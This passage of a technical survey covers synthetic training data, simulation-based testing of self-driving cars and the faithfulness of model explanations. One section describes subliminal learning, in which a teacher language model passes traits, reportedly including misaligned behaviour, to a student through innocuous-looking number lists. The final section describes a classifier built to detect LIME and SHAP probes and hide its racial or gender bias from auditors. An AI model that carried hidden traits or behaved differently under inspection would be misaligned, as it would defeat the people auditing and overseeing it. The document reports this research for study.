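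Extra images also usually mean extra training, which can make synthetic data look more useful than it is. Zhu and colleagues, for example, trained each detector for 100 passes through its training set, so the detectors with more images trained for longer. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) controls for this by comparing models after the same number of training steps. Under that comparison, traditional augmentation, such as flipping or cropping real images, achieved most of the largest gains that synthetic images had produced. The generators were trained only on the classifier's training data. Their images helped most when a classifier could not easily distinguish them from real ones and the original model had room to improve, which is consistent with the role of divergence in the domain adaptation bound.

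### Checking generated images before training

If the generator matters this much, developers would like to assess its images before training on them. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, propose checks for this. They compared two sets of 60,000 generated images with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs (32 by 32 pixels) of ten kinds of object, such as frogs and trucks. One generated set was CIFAKE, a public set made with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the other came from EDM, a more recent generator. They trained three classifiers on each set and tested them on 10,000 real photographs.

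The classifiers trained on EDM images did nearly as well as those trained on photographs, but those trained on CIFAKE did much worse, most of all on frogs. The smallest classifier, MobileNetV2, had an F1 score on frogs of 0.86 after training on photographs and 0.12 after training on CIFAKE. A high F1 score means that a classifier finds most of the frogs and is usually right when it reports one.

One of the proposed checks uses DINOv3, a vision model that converts each image into a list of numbers describing its visual features. The researchers reduced these lists to two dimensions and, for each class, such as frogs, measured the distance between the centre of the real images and the centre of the generated ones. Classes with larger distances tended to lose more accuracy.

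The other check compares the entropy of the brightness values, a measure of how varied they are. The correlation between a class's entropy mismatch and its loss in F1 ranged from 0.56 to 0.87, depending on the classifier and how the researchers measured brightness. Each correlation is based on only ten classes. The mismatch did not predict precision, which is the share of a classifier's "frog" answers, for example, that are right.

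Both checks need real photographs of every class for comparison, so neither would work for an event that nobody has photographed. Paxton and colleagues also set no cut-off for either check at which a developer should reject a set of images.

They do suggest an acceptable mix. When 30–40% of the training images were real, they found no significant difference from training on photographs alone. With 10% real images, performance improved sharply but stayed well below that level. When MobileNetV2, already trained on CIFAKE, was trained on that 10% for another 150 passes, its frog score rose to 0.74, still short of 0.86.

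The 30–40% figure corresponds to at least 15,000 photographs, and the researchers don't report how the classifiers would have done with those photographs alone. The CIFAKE images may therefore have contributed nothing. The mixing experiment does show that this many photographs can largely undo the damage from a poor generator on this task.

The figure also shouldn't be applied to driving. A CIFAR-10 image shows one object filling a tiny frame, whereas a street scene contains many objects at different distances, some partly hidden. In the village-road experiment, half the images in the largest training set were real, and 12 of the 13 detectors still did worse than with real images alone. Paxton and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to specialised images such as medical scans.

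### Shortcuts from generator artefacts

In another test, Paxton and colleagues tried to fix the frog problem by replacing only the generated frogs with real photographs and leaving the other nine classes synthetic. The share of real frogs that one classifier, ResNet50, recognised rose by 92 percentage points. But it also began labelling many other animals as frogs, so its precision on frogs fell by 52 points. Its average F1 score over all ten classes fell too.

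A likely explanation is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in use. In the training data, only the frog class had real photographs, so anything that distinguished a photograph from a generated image predicted "frog", but every test image was a photograph.

*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) isolates this effect. The researchers taught a model new classes in batches. They assumed that privacy concerns ruled out keeping photographs of the old classes, so they used an image generator to recreate them. At each stage, the images of old classes were all synthetic, while the newest batch included real photographs.

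The researchers then tested the model on real photographs of all the classes. When given a photograph's batch, the model usually named the right class, so the generated images had taught it what the old classes looked like. Without that information, it assigned photographs of old classes overwhelmingly to the newest batch, because it had learned to associate real images with new classes.

To correct this, they also generated images of the newest classes. They compared real and generated images of the same class to estimate which internal features marked an image as real or generated, then made the model rely less on those features. On four image datasets, their method did better than other methods that keep no old photographs.

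Developers of driving systems could create the same problem when they use synthetic data for rare cases. If they add rendered wheelchair users to a training set in which all other pedestrians are real, a detector could learn to identify wheelchair users by their rendered texture and then miss real ones. It would still score well on a test set built the same way. Rendering ordinary pedestrians as well would remove the association. The laboratory researchers took a similar precaution by generating pipettes both with and without bubbles.

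Artefacts in training images can lower a model's accuracy even when they don't reveal the label. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) describes an experiment that added a generator's artefacts to real images at increasing strengths, while keeping the original content as far as possible. On a dataset of aircraft types, which differ in small details such as engine layout, artefacts of any strength lowered accuracy on real images. On ImageNet, whose categories are much broader, accuracy fell only once the artefacts were fairly strong. Even real aircraft images with strong artefacts were better training data than fully synthetic ones, so the synthetic images must also have had the wrong content.

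### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. A teacher language model with some trait generates data that seem unrelated to the trait, and a student model trained on those data acquires it. This effect is harder to detect than a rendering artefact, which a person can often see or a classifier can at least detect.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. They instructed a teacher to love a certain animal, asked it to continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any answer that wasn't a properly formatted list. They then trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked for its favourite animal. A control student trained on numbers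 from a teacher with no such instruction.

The effect appeared but varied widely. In the most striking case, which used politicians instead of animals, a student based on the Qwen2.5-7B model named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students trained on numbers from teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma model and almost absent in Ministral. It also occurred when the teacher produced chess moves instead of numbers, though less strongly.

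Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers. A setting called the rank controls how many numbers are added. They found that transfer was strongest at certain ranks and disappeared when they trained the whole model. In one case, a Qwen model's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only when training and testing used the same opening instructions. Without those instructions, the figure never exceeded 13.1%.

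These results make the effect look fragile but still relevant, because many commercial services use LoRA to customise models. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's training service, whose method is not public, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains those results too.

The student also needs to share a base model with the teacher. Cloud and colleagues reported no transfer when the two started from different base models, and the replication used the same base for both. One possible reason is that training happens to link certain numbers with certain words inside a model, and these links differ between models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. When a model was pushed along that direction while generating numbers, a student trained on those numbers named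 cats about 20 times as often as the original model did. Removing the direction prevented the transfer.

The filter's failure is the main problem for anyone inspecting training data, because it removed everything except numbers and the trait still got through. van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to distinguish the numbers of a teacher model that loved pandas from the control numbers. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A more powerful detector might do better, but a person reading the lists could not tell them apart. Developers therefore need to record which model generated the data, which base model it came from and what instructions it had.

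They can also test the finished student, but only for traits they think to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, which a test for the original trait can miss. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait in 53 of 56 cases. This happened even when the teacher hated the trait. Students of owl-hating teachers never named the owl as their favourite animal, so asking for their favourite would not have revealed the shift.

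Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, although Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behaviour. None involved a driving system or an ad platform. A company that trained a brand-safety classifier on pages written by a model with the same base would meet the shared-base condition, but no one has tested whether a transmitted trait would change the classifier's ratings.

### Whole systems and missing events

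All the driving experiments above score models on individual images, but a car's software follows objects over many frames, predicts where they will go and decides when to brake. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, it may find them in the next, with no effect on the driving. Another detector with the same mAP could miss the same person in every frame, so that the car fails to stop. mAP also gives all 14 classes in the village-road experiment equal weight, so a drop in detecting trees lowers mAP as much as the same drop in detecting people. Developers have to test the complete vehicle to find out how a change in mAP affects the driving.

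A real test set can also lack the rare events that matter most. Zhu and colleagues chose test images that cover all 14 classes, but an object outside those classes affects the score only if a detector mistakes it for one of them. Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials*, give encounters with emergency vehicles as an example of events that are hard to capture on real roads. The same scarcity leaves developers with few real images for testing whether simulated training on such events worked.

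## Tests in simulation compared with tests on the road

The most direct way to test a complete vehicle is to drive it on public roads and count what goes wrong. For fatal crashes, this takes an impractical amount of driving.

### How many miles a road test needs

Suppose a car causes deaths at a rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without causing one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A tester who sees no deaths in 3/r miles can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below r. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By the same rule, 300 images without a mistake give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

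Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to American roads in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven on those roads, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. To cover that distance, a fleet of 100 cars would have to drive day and night at 25 miles per hour for 12.5 years without a death. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

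Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes even longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the car's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, testers would need to drive it about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. For a 5% improvement, they would need 215 billion miles.

Measuring the rate of more frequent events takes far less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show a rate below theirs. Showing a 20% lower injury rate would take 161 million miles, less than the nearly 200 million that Waymo reports. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about injuries and minor crashes from road records long before they can draw conclusions about deaths.

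Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, is more optimistic and concludes that a "Vision Zero" criterion for fatal crashes typically requires only millions of miles. But Young's figure for Sweden is 1.9 billion miles, because Swedish drivers already have so few fatal crashes. The benchmark also changes over time. The American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that matched human drivers that year would have had a much higher death rate than human drivers in 2013.

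### Why software updates weaken the evidence

The rule of three assumes the failure rate stays the same throughout the test. But a driving company keeps changing its software, and the miles driven before an update are evidence about the old version.

Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a month and receives a monthly update. A month without a death shows only that the current version's rate is below 60 per 100 million miles, which is about 55 times the human rate. To claim a lower rate, the company has to count earlier miles, which requires arguing that the new version is no worse than the old one in the conditions those miles covered.

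That argument is easy to make if the update changed only the passenger display. It is much harder if the company retrained a neural network, because retraining can change all of its weights. If the network's outputs are opaque, engineers can't confirm by inspecting the network that its handling of cyclists at night, for example, has not changed, so they have to test it again.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, give this need for renewed evidence as one reason developers use simulation. Another is that road tests expose the public to the failures testers hope to find. A simulator can run a new version through thousands of stored scenarios in parallel, including ones in which the car hits someone.

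### Ways to simulate a drive

In log replay, the simplest method, engineers feed sensor recordings from a real drive to the new software and compare its decisions with what the original driver did. The images are real, but the software's decisions don't affect them, so if it decides to brake, the recording continues as though it hadn't. Engineers call this an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the software's steering and braking move the simulated car, which changes what its sensors receive next.

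Small errors can accumulate in a closed loop that an open-loop test cannot reveal. A car that steers slightly too far left on one frame starts the next frame from a slightly worse position. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, compared open-loop and closed-loop results on nuPlan, a public driving dataset. The correlation was only about 0.43 for near-collisions at intersections, meaning moments when the car was less than a second from hitting something. Both tests were simulations, so a simulation that takes less compute can be a poor guide even to one that takes more.

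Rendered simulators such as CARLA can run closed-loop tests because they draw a new image for whatever position the car reaches. They also let researchers change one thing at a time. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark built on CARLA, pairs each unusual route with an ordinary one at the same location and in the same traffic, so that a difference in the score reflects the unusual feature. Its developers don't claim that the results transfer directly to real roads. The comparison may still be informative if the absolute scores are wrong, provided that the simulator's flaws affect both routes equally.

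In neural reconstruction, a model learns a three-dimensional scene from images recorded on a real drive and then renders it from positions the car never occupied. This allows closed-loop tests with realistic images, but only near the original route, because the recording contains no information about what lay out of view.

Generative world models remove that restriction by generating whatever the recording lacks. The Waymo World Model, for example, can start from a recorded event and continue it with generated sensor data. Waymo's engineers can make requests in plain language and change the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also specify how the simulated car drives, such as to see whether it could have gone ahead safely instead of yielding.

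The model also accepts ordinary dashcam video and converts it into what the robotaxi's cameras and lidar would have recorded. Waymo says this gives the highest degree of realism because the simulation derives from actual footage. That claim is reasonable for the images, but a dashcam has no lidar, so the model has to infer every distance. Long scenes are also difficult because the quality becomes harder to keep stable as a simulation continues. Waymo uses a more efficient version of the model for these scenes.

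Waymo's February 2026 announcement gives no measurement of fidelity and doesn't compare how the driving software behaves in real scenes and in generated versions of them. It also doesn't report how often simulated road users behave implausibly, or whether the model would have predicted failures that later occurred on the road, such as those behind Waymo's recalls. The company may have measured all of this privately. It could do so for common scenes by regenerating drives that its fleet has already recorded, but it would have little or no real footage to compare with a generated scene of an elephant on the road.

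### What researchers have measured

If a simulator is easier than the real world, software can pass tests that it would fail on the road, giving testers false confidence. Engineers may also spend their time fixing problems that exist only in the simulator, because it is harder than the real world or unrealistic in some other way.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues collected 235 peer-reviewed studies of the reality gap between simulated and real driving tests. About three quarters of the studies try to reduce the gap, and nearly all include measurement or validation. But only 61 report more than one type of measure, such as the similarity of the sensor data and the similarity of the car's behaviour. A safety argument needs evidence that the car will pass and fail the same tests in simulation as on the road, and making simulated images look more real doesn't provide it. For the same reason,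 regulators who accept simulated results want separate evidence that the simulator is credible. The survey excludes industrial reports, so companies may know more than the published research suggests.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did compare passes and failures directly. They used a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor that served as its lidar, on indoor tracks a few metres across. A motion-capture system tracked the car's position to within a millimetre, and a digital copy of the car and tracks ran in a simulator. This let them run the same course in four ways:

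- **Software simulation:** the car, its surroundings and its sensor data are all simulated.
- **Vehicle in the loop:** the real car drives on the real track, but its software receives simulated sensor data that follow the car's actual position.
- **Mixed reality:** the real car uses its real sensors, and the researchers insert virtual obstacles into the sensor data.
- **Physical test:** the car, track, sensors and obstacles are all real.

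The researchers tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that converts camera images directly into steering and throttle commands. They had trained it on nearly 180,000 real images from 50 laps of one room. The other was a modular system that finds obstacles by grouping lidar points, plans a path around them and follows it.

The easier course had obstacles on straight sections. The harder one had an obstacle on a bend and another immediately after it. A third course was in a different room, with a background that the camera network had never seen. A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane. These are the failures out of the total number of runs:

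| System and course | Physical test | Software simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, straights | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera, bend | 0/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera, new room | 3/3 | 0/3 | not run | 3/3 |
| Lidar, straights | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Lidar, bend | 4/8 | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 |
| Lidar, new room | 0/3 | 0/3 | not run | 0/3 |

On the bend, the simulator wrongly showed the camera system failing and made the lidar system look more reliable than it was. The camera network had learned from real images, so the simulated ones were a distribution shift, and the car left the lane every time. Putting the real car on the track didn't help, because the network still received simulated images. In the new room, the unfamiliar background made the real car leave the lane, but the simulator missed this failure because it didn't reproduce the background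 closely enough.

The lidar system failed half its physical runs on the bend, with two collisions and two lane departures. To find the cause, the researchers bypassed the lidar and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The physical car then completed all eight runs. The fault was therefore in detecting the obstacles, not in the planner. It had not appeared in simulation because the simulator supplied idealised lidar data.

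The researchers also measured how far each car's path was from the physical car's, using the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and neither turns back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let both finish. For the camera system on the bend, it was 3.25 metres in software simulation, on a track only 4 metres square, and 0.30 metres in mixed reality.

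Some of the gap came from the simulated car's mechanics. Given the same steering commands, it turned left with a radius 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres, but its right-turn radius was 0.16 metres too small. The researchers suspect that the real car steers asymmetrically and that the digital copy matched only its right turns. Driving the real car removes this error, but the sensor data mattered more in these tests. The lidar system's simulated and physical paths differed by 0.25 metres when it was given the obstacles' true positions and by 1.37 metres when it had to detect them.

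Mixed reality reproduced every pass and failure rate in the table. That is encouraging, but it had the advantage that most of each image came from the real camera and only the inserted objects were artificial. It also requires a real car, a real track and precise tracking, so it can't supply the millions of runs that make simulation attractive. Its best use may be rechecking selected cases, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, without endangering anyone.

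The study made few runs. If the lidar system had been equally likely to fail in both tests, a split as uneven as 4 to 0 in eight runs each would still occur about 8% of the time. For the camera system's false alarm, where the split was 5 to 0, the figure is under 1%. The researchers acknowledge that their simulator is not fully photorealistic and that this may have exaggerated the gap. They expect problems of a similar kind but a different size with full-scale cars and industrial simulators. The study is good evidence that false alarms and false confidence both occur, sometimes on the same course, but it doesn't indicate how often they would occur in Waymo's simulator.

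### Comparing errors instead of pixels

If similar-looking images aren't enough, developers need another way to judge a simulator. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, propose comparing the mistakes that a model makes on real and synthetic versions of the same scene. They call this instance-level fidelity because it concerns individual images, not whole datasets, and they define four kinds:

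- **Input-value fidelity:** the synthetic image is close to a real one pixel by pixel.
- **Latent-feature fidelity:** the images produce similar activity inside the network.
- **Output-value fidelity:** the network gives similar outputs for both.
- **Safety-aware fidelity:** the outputs agree about everything that matters for safety.

Pixel similarity doesn't guarantee similar outputs, because a change too small for a person to notice can alter a neural network's output. The guarantee would hold only if someone had proved that the output stays nearly the same for all changes up to a certain size, and the images differed by less than that. Requiring similar outputs, however, is stricter than necessary for safety. If a simulator draws a car 200 metres away badly and the detector misses it, a slow-moving vehicle is in no danger.

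The safety-aware definition starts from a written description of a scene, such as "one car close ahead, one far away, rain". Engineers decide which items matter for safety, in this case the close car. A synthetic image has safety-aware fidelity if at least one real image that fits the description leads the detector to the same result on those items. This applies to mistakes as well as successes, so if the detector misses the close car in the synthetic image, it must also miss it in some real image of such a scene.

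This definition is quite weak because it requires only one matching real image. Suppose a detector misses the close car in 1 of 100 real images that fit the description. A synthetic image would then satisfy the definition whether the detector misses the car or finds it. Every image from a simulator could therefore satisfy the definition even if the detector's failure rate in simulation were far from its rate on real images.

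Cheng and colleagues made a stricter comparison by pairing each synthetic image with one real image. They took 90 photographs from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and restyled them with image-generation tools. One version imitated CARLA's graphics, and two others came from a generator guided by the photograph's outlines or by its estimated depths. They ran three object detectors on each pair and counted the objects that a detector found in one image but missed in the other. As a rough substitute for a proper safety analysis, they ignored small objects, assuming these were too far away to matter.

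One example contains six nearby cars. The detector missed two of them in the photograph, but in the synthetic version it found those two and missed a different one. Because it missed cars in both images, an overall error rate could make the synthetic test look fairly accurate, even though the test reproduced neither of the real mistakes and added a new one.

The CARLA-style images had the fewest inconsistencies. The researchers then adjusted the contrast, brightness and sharpness of each synthetic set to reduce them. On the CARLA-style images, the best of the 125 settings produced 12% to 19% fewer inconsistencies than the worst, depending on the detector. But even the best setting left at least 105 across the 90 pairs, an average of more than one per pair. The best setting also differed between detectors, so a developer might have to recalibrate the simulator whenever the detector changes.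 The researchers chose and scored the settings on the same 90 pairs, so the improvement might not carry over to new scenes.

Restyling a photograph also avoids the harder task of building the same scene from scratch. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to describe photographs and DALL-E 3 to draw new images from the descriptions, they couldn't control how many vehicles appeared or where. Because they couldn't match individual objects between the photographs and the new images, they could only compare the overall rates at which detectors missed nearby objects. Waymo's layout controls could help, but checking the detector's mistakes would still require a real counterpart for each generated scene.

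### Searching for failures

Testers who sample ordinary traffic at random, in simulation or on the road, spend most of their effort on uneventful driving. Falsification is a deliberate search for failures. Engineers write the requirement as a score, such as the smallest distance between the car and a pedestrian minus a one-metre safety margin. An optimisation program varies the pedestrian's speed, the moment they step out and the height of the sun, runs the simulation, and uses the score to choose what to try next. If the score falls below zero, the car has violated the requirement.

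Adaptive stress testing, a related method, looks for likely failures rather than any failure. A learning algorithm chooses small disturbances at each moment of the simulation, such as sensor noise or a change in a pedestrian's pace. It receives a reward for causing a collision and a penalty for disturbances that are improbable under the engineers' model of traffic. After many attempts, it tends to find collisions that result from fairly likely disturbances, which engineers would usually want to fix first.

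Either method can show that a failure exists, at least in the simulator. A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence of safety, partly because it can vary only what engineers include. In the IIHS tests, two cars failed to slow for a mannequin wearing reflective strips. A search that varied the pedestrian's speed and position but not their clothing would never have found that problem.

The search can also miss a failure that lies within its range. If a car fails in 1 of every 10,000 combinations of the chosen settings, a thousand random runs have only about a 10% chance of hitting a failure. An optimiser does better when the score falls gradually as the settings approach the failure, for example because the car brakes later and later. It gets no guidance if the detector works perfectly until the sun reaches a certain angle and then loses the pedestrian.

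Testers also cannot convert a search that finds no failures into a failure rate. The rule of three applies only to runs that represent normal use, whereas in a search testers choose each run because it looks dangerous. The result also depends on the simulator's accuracy. In the model-car study, a search on the bend might have found nothing wrong with the lidar system, because the simulated lidar left out the errors that caused the system's failures.

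Failures that a search finds also need checking, because the camera system's failures on the same bend were false alarms. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco suggest replaying simulated failures with a real car in the loop or in mixed reality. That is a sensible use of scarce track time, but it catches only false alarms. To find false confidence, testers must also repeat on the road some scenarios that the software passed in simulation.

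### Correcting simulated results with real runs

Running the same scenarios in simulation and in the real world also makes it possible to estimate the simulator's error and subtract it. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 simulated scenarios and the car fails in 0.5% of them. The developer then picks 200 further scenarios at random and runs each one both in simulation and on a test track. The real car fails in 3 of them (1.5%) and the simulated car in 1 (0.5%). In the paired scenarios, the simulator's failure rate was therefore 1 percentage point too low. The corrected estimate is:

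simulated rate + (real rate − simulated rate in the paired scenarios) = 0.5% + (1.5% − 0.5%) = 1.5%

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a framework for evaluating robots, calls the term in brackets the rectifier. It removes any consistent bias in the simulator, even if the developer doesn't know why the simulator was too optimistic. The statistical method is called prediction-powered inference, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies it to robots that handle objects.

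In this example the corrected estimate equals the real failure rate in the 200 pairs. The 10,000 simulated runs would have changed the estimate if the paired scenarios had been unusually hard. If the simulated car had failed in 2 of the 200 pairs, twice its usual rate, the correction would have been only half a percentage point and the final estimate 1.0%.

The interval around the corrected estimate is wide because the correction depends on a handful of failures. If the simulated failure happened in a scenario where the real car also failed, the real and simulated results disagree in only two scenarios, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 2.9%. If it happened in a different scenario, they disagree in four, and the interval runs from zero to about 3.5%. The same approximation for the 200 real runs alone gives zero to 3.2%, so a simulator that predicts real failures poorly can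 make the estimate less precise than using only the real runs. All these intervals are rough because there are so few failures, and an exact calculation for the real runs alone gives 0.3% to 4.3%.

Adding simulated runs would hardly narrow the interval, because it would reduce only the uncertainty in the 0.5% figure, which is already tiny. To halve the interval's width, the developer would need about four times as many paired scenarios.

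Luo and colleagues avoid the risk of making matters worse by giving the simulator's results a weight that depends on how well they predict the real ones. With n paired runs, k simulated runs and a correlation of ρ between real and simulated results, the best weight multiplies the variance of the estimate by:

1 − ρ² × k/(n + k)

If the correlation is zero, this equals 1 and the simulation adds nothing. In the example above, the correlation is about 0.57 if the simulated failure coincides with a real one, which reduces the variance by about a third. If the two failures don't coincide, the correlation is very close to zero.

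The method worked well when Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip company Nvidia, tried it on real driving. They estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle from 138 real drives through intersections, a neural reconstruction of each one and 781 further simulated drives. Real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and the correction reduced the variance by 83%. Without simulation, the same precision would have taken 807 real drives. But on a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the variance fell by less than 1%.

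The intersection result is impressive, but it concerns a quantity that can be measured on every drive. Collisions are much rarer, so a developer would have few real ones to compare with simulated ones. The real and simulated drives also used the same version of the driving software. A new version might take a different route through the intersection, where the reconstruction is less accurate, which could lower the correlation. Luo and colleagues note that their method estimates averages, not rare extremes, and assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of actual use. Test teams often favour difficult scenarios and may avoid running the most dangerous ones with a real car, and either habit would bias the correction.

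The rule of three also limits the paired approach when measuring deaths. If 200 random pairs include no scenario that the car passed in simulation and failed in reality, such scenarios could still make up as much as 1.5% of the total. To show by this method alone that a simulator misses fatal crashes less often than once in 100 million miles, a developer would need about 300 million miles of paired driving, slightly more than the road test that the simulator was meant to replace.

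## Experiments on explanations of model outputs

No fleet can drive far enough to encounter every rare failure, so engineers want to find some by learning how the model reaches its outputs. If they knew that a detector recognised pedestrians mainly by their legs, they could test it on people in long coats straight away. For a deep neural network, they usually have to rely on a post-hoc explanation, which helps them find failures only if it is faithful to how the model reached its output. Researchers test faithfulness by changing a model, its inputs or its written reasoning and observing the effect on the explanation and the output.

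### Gradient maps

A gradient map, also called a saliency map, marks the pixels to which an image classifier's output is most sensitive. To measure this sensitivity, the method computes the derivative of the classifier's score for one class, such as "pedestrian", with respect to each pixel. The derivative is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

For a model that computes 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the derivatives are 3 and 0.5, which describe the model completely. In a deep network, the derivatives differ from image to image and hold only for small changes. They can also be close to zero for important parts of an image. If a pedestrian's head and legs are each enough to make the network certain, a small change to either hardly affects the score, and a saliency map based on the derivatives may leave out both.

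A variant called integrated gradients reduces this problem. It starts from a blank image, changes it into the real one in small steps and averages each pixel's derivative across those steps. It then multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's real and blank values. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network. Grad-CAM takes the derivatives at the network's last convolutional layer, where each value summarises a patch of the image, so its maps are coarser.

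Saliency maps show which parts of an image matter to the network but not what it does with them. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same.

### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs, so an auditor can use them on a model whose workings are secret. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with different incomes, debts and so on, and records the model's output for each one. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the real application. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises:

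Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the bank's model, x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) is that copy's weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many features. SHAP minimises the same expression but takes its weights and penalty from game theory (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019, *Fooling LIME and SHAP*).

SHAP's results are estimates of Shapley values, a way of dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players are the input features, and the payout is the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. With n features, the value of feature i is:

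φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features other than i, and |S| is the number of features in S. SHAP calculates v(S) by keeping the real values of the features in S, filling in the others from a background dataset and averaging the model's outputs. The second bracket is the change in this average when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

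Take a braking model with two features: whether the object ahead has a person's shape and whether it is moving into the car's path. To keep the example simple, suppose the background is always an object with neither feature. The model's output is 10% for that object, 30% for a stationary person, 20% for a moving object of another shape and 90% for a moving person. For the moving person, the Shapley values in percentage points are:

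- **Shape:** ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (90 − 20) = 45
- **Movement:** ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (90 − 30) = 35

The two Shapley values add up to 80, the difference between 90% and 10%. Suppose a second model gives 55% for the stationary person and 45% for the moving object of another shape, with the other two outputs unchanged. Its Shapley values for the moving person are also 45 and 35. If the car brakes whenever the output exceeds 50%, the second model brakes for a stationary person and the first doesn't. An engineer who saw only these values couldn't tell the models apart, even though the values are exact.

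A model with 30 features has over a billion possible feature sets, so in practice SHAP samples them. The altered copies that both methods use are synthetic data, and some are unrealistic. LIME changes each feature separately, for example, so it could create a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years of work experience.

### Maps from networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether gradient maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys the network's ability to classify anything, so a map that explains its decisions should change substantially.

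Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the model's layers, but guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same however many layers they randomised. In an integrated gradients map of a bird, the outline was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost immediately. The outline survives because integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the image.

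In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. The networks reproduced the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. The researchers also showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps. An engineer could easily see the outline of a pedestrian in such a map and conclude that the network had recognised one.

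*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight test depends on the task. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Many ordinary test photographs show a single object on a plain background, so any method has little else to highlight.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to an image classifier with built-in, patch-level explanation maps. The maps changed a great deal when the weights changed. This result is necessary for a map to be faithful but doesn't prove that it is, because a misleading map could also depend on the weights.

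### A biased model that passed for fair

Slack and colleagues hid a model's bias from LIME and SHAP by exploiting the unrealistic altered records that both methods create. They trained a detector to tell real records from altered ones, then built a classifier that applied a biased rule, based only on race or gender, to real records and a harmless rule to altered ones. Because LIME and SHAP rely heavily on altered records, their explanations mostly described the harmless rule.

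The table shows how often, in the attack with one harmless feature, that feature displaced race or gender as the most important one. The last column shows how often the classifier built to fool SHAP still made the same decision as the biased rule on real records.

| Dataset | Hidden feature | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Same decision as biased rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
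| Communities and crime | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The classifier built to fool LIME made the same decision as the biased rule on every real record. In one explanation, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the coefficient for an invented, irrelevant feature went from 0 to 0.42. Fooling SHAP was harder. On the communities data, the classifier built to fool it departed from the biased rule in a quarter of its decisions, which removed some of the bias.

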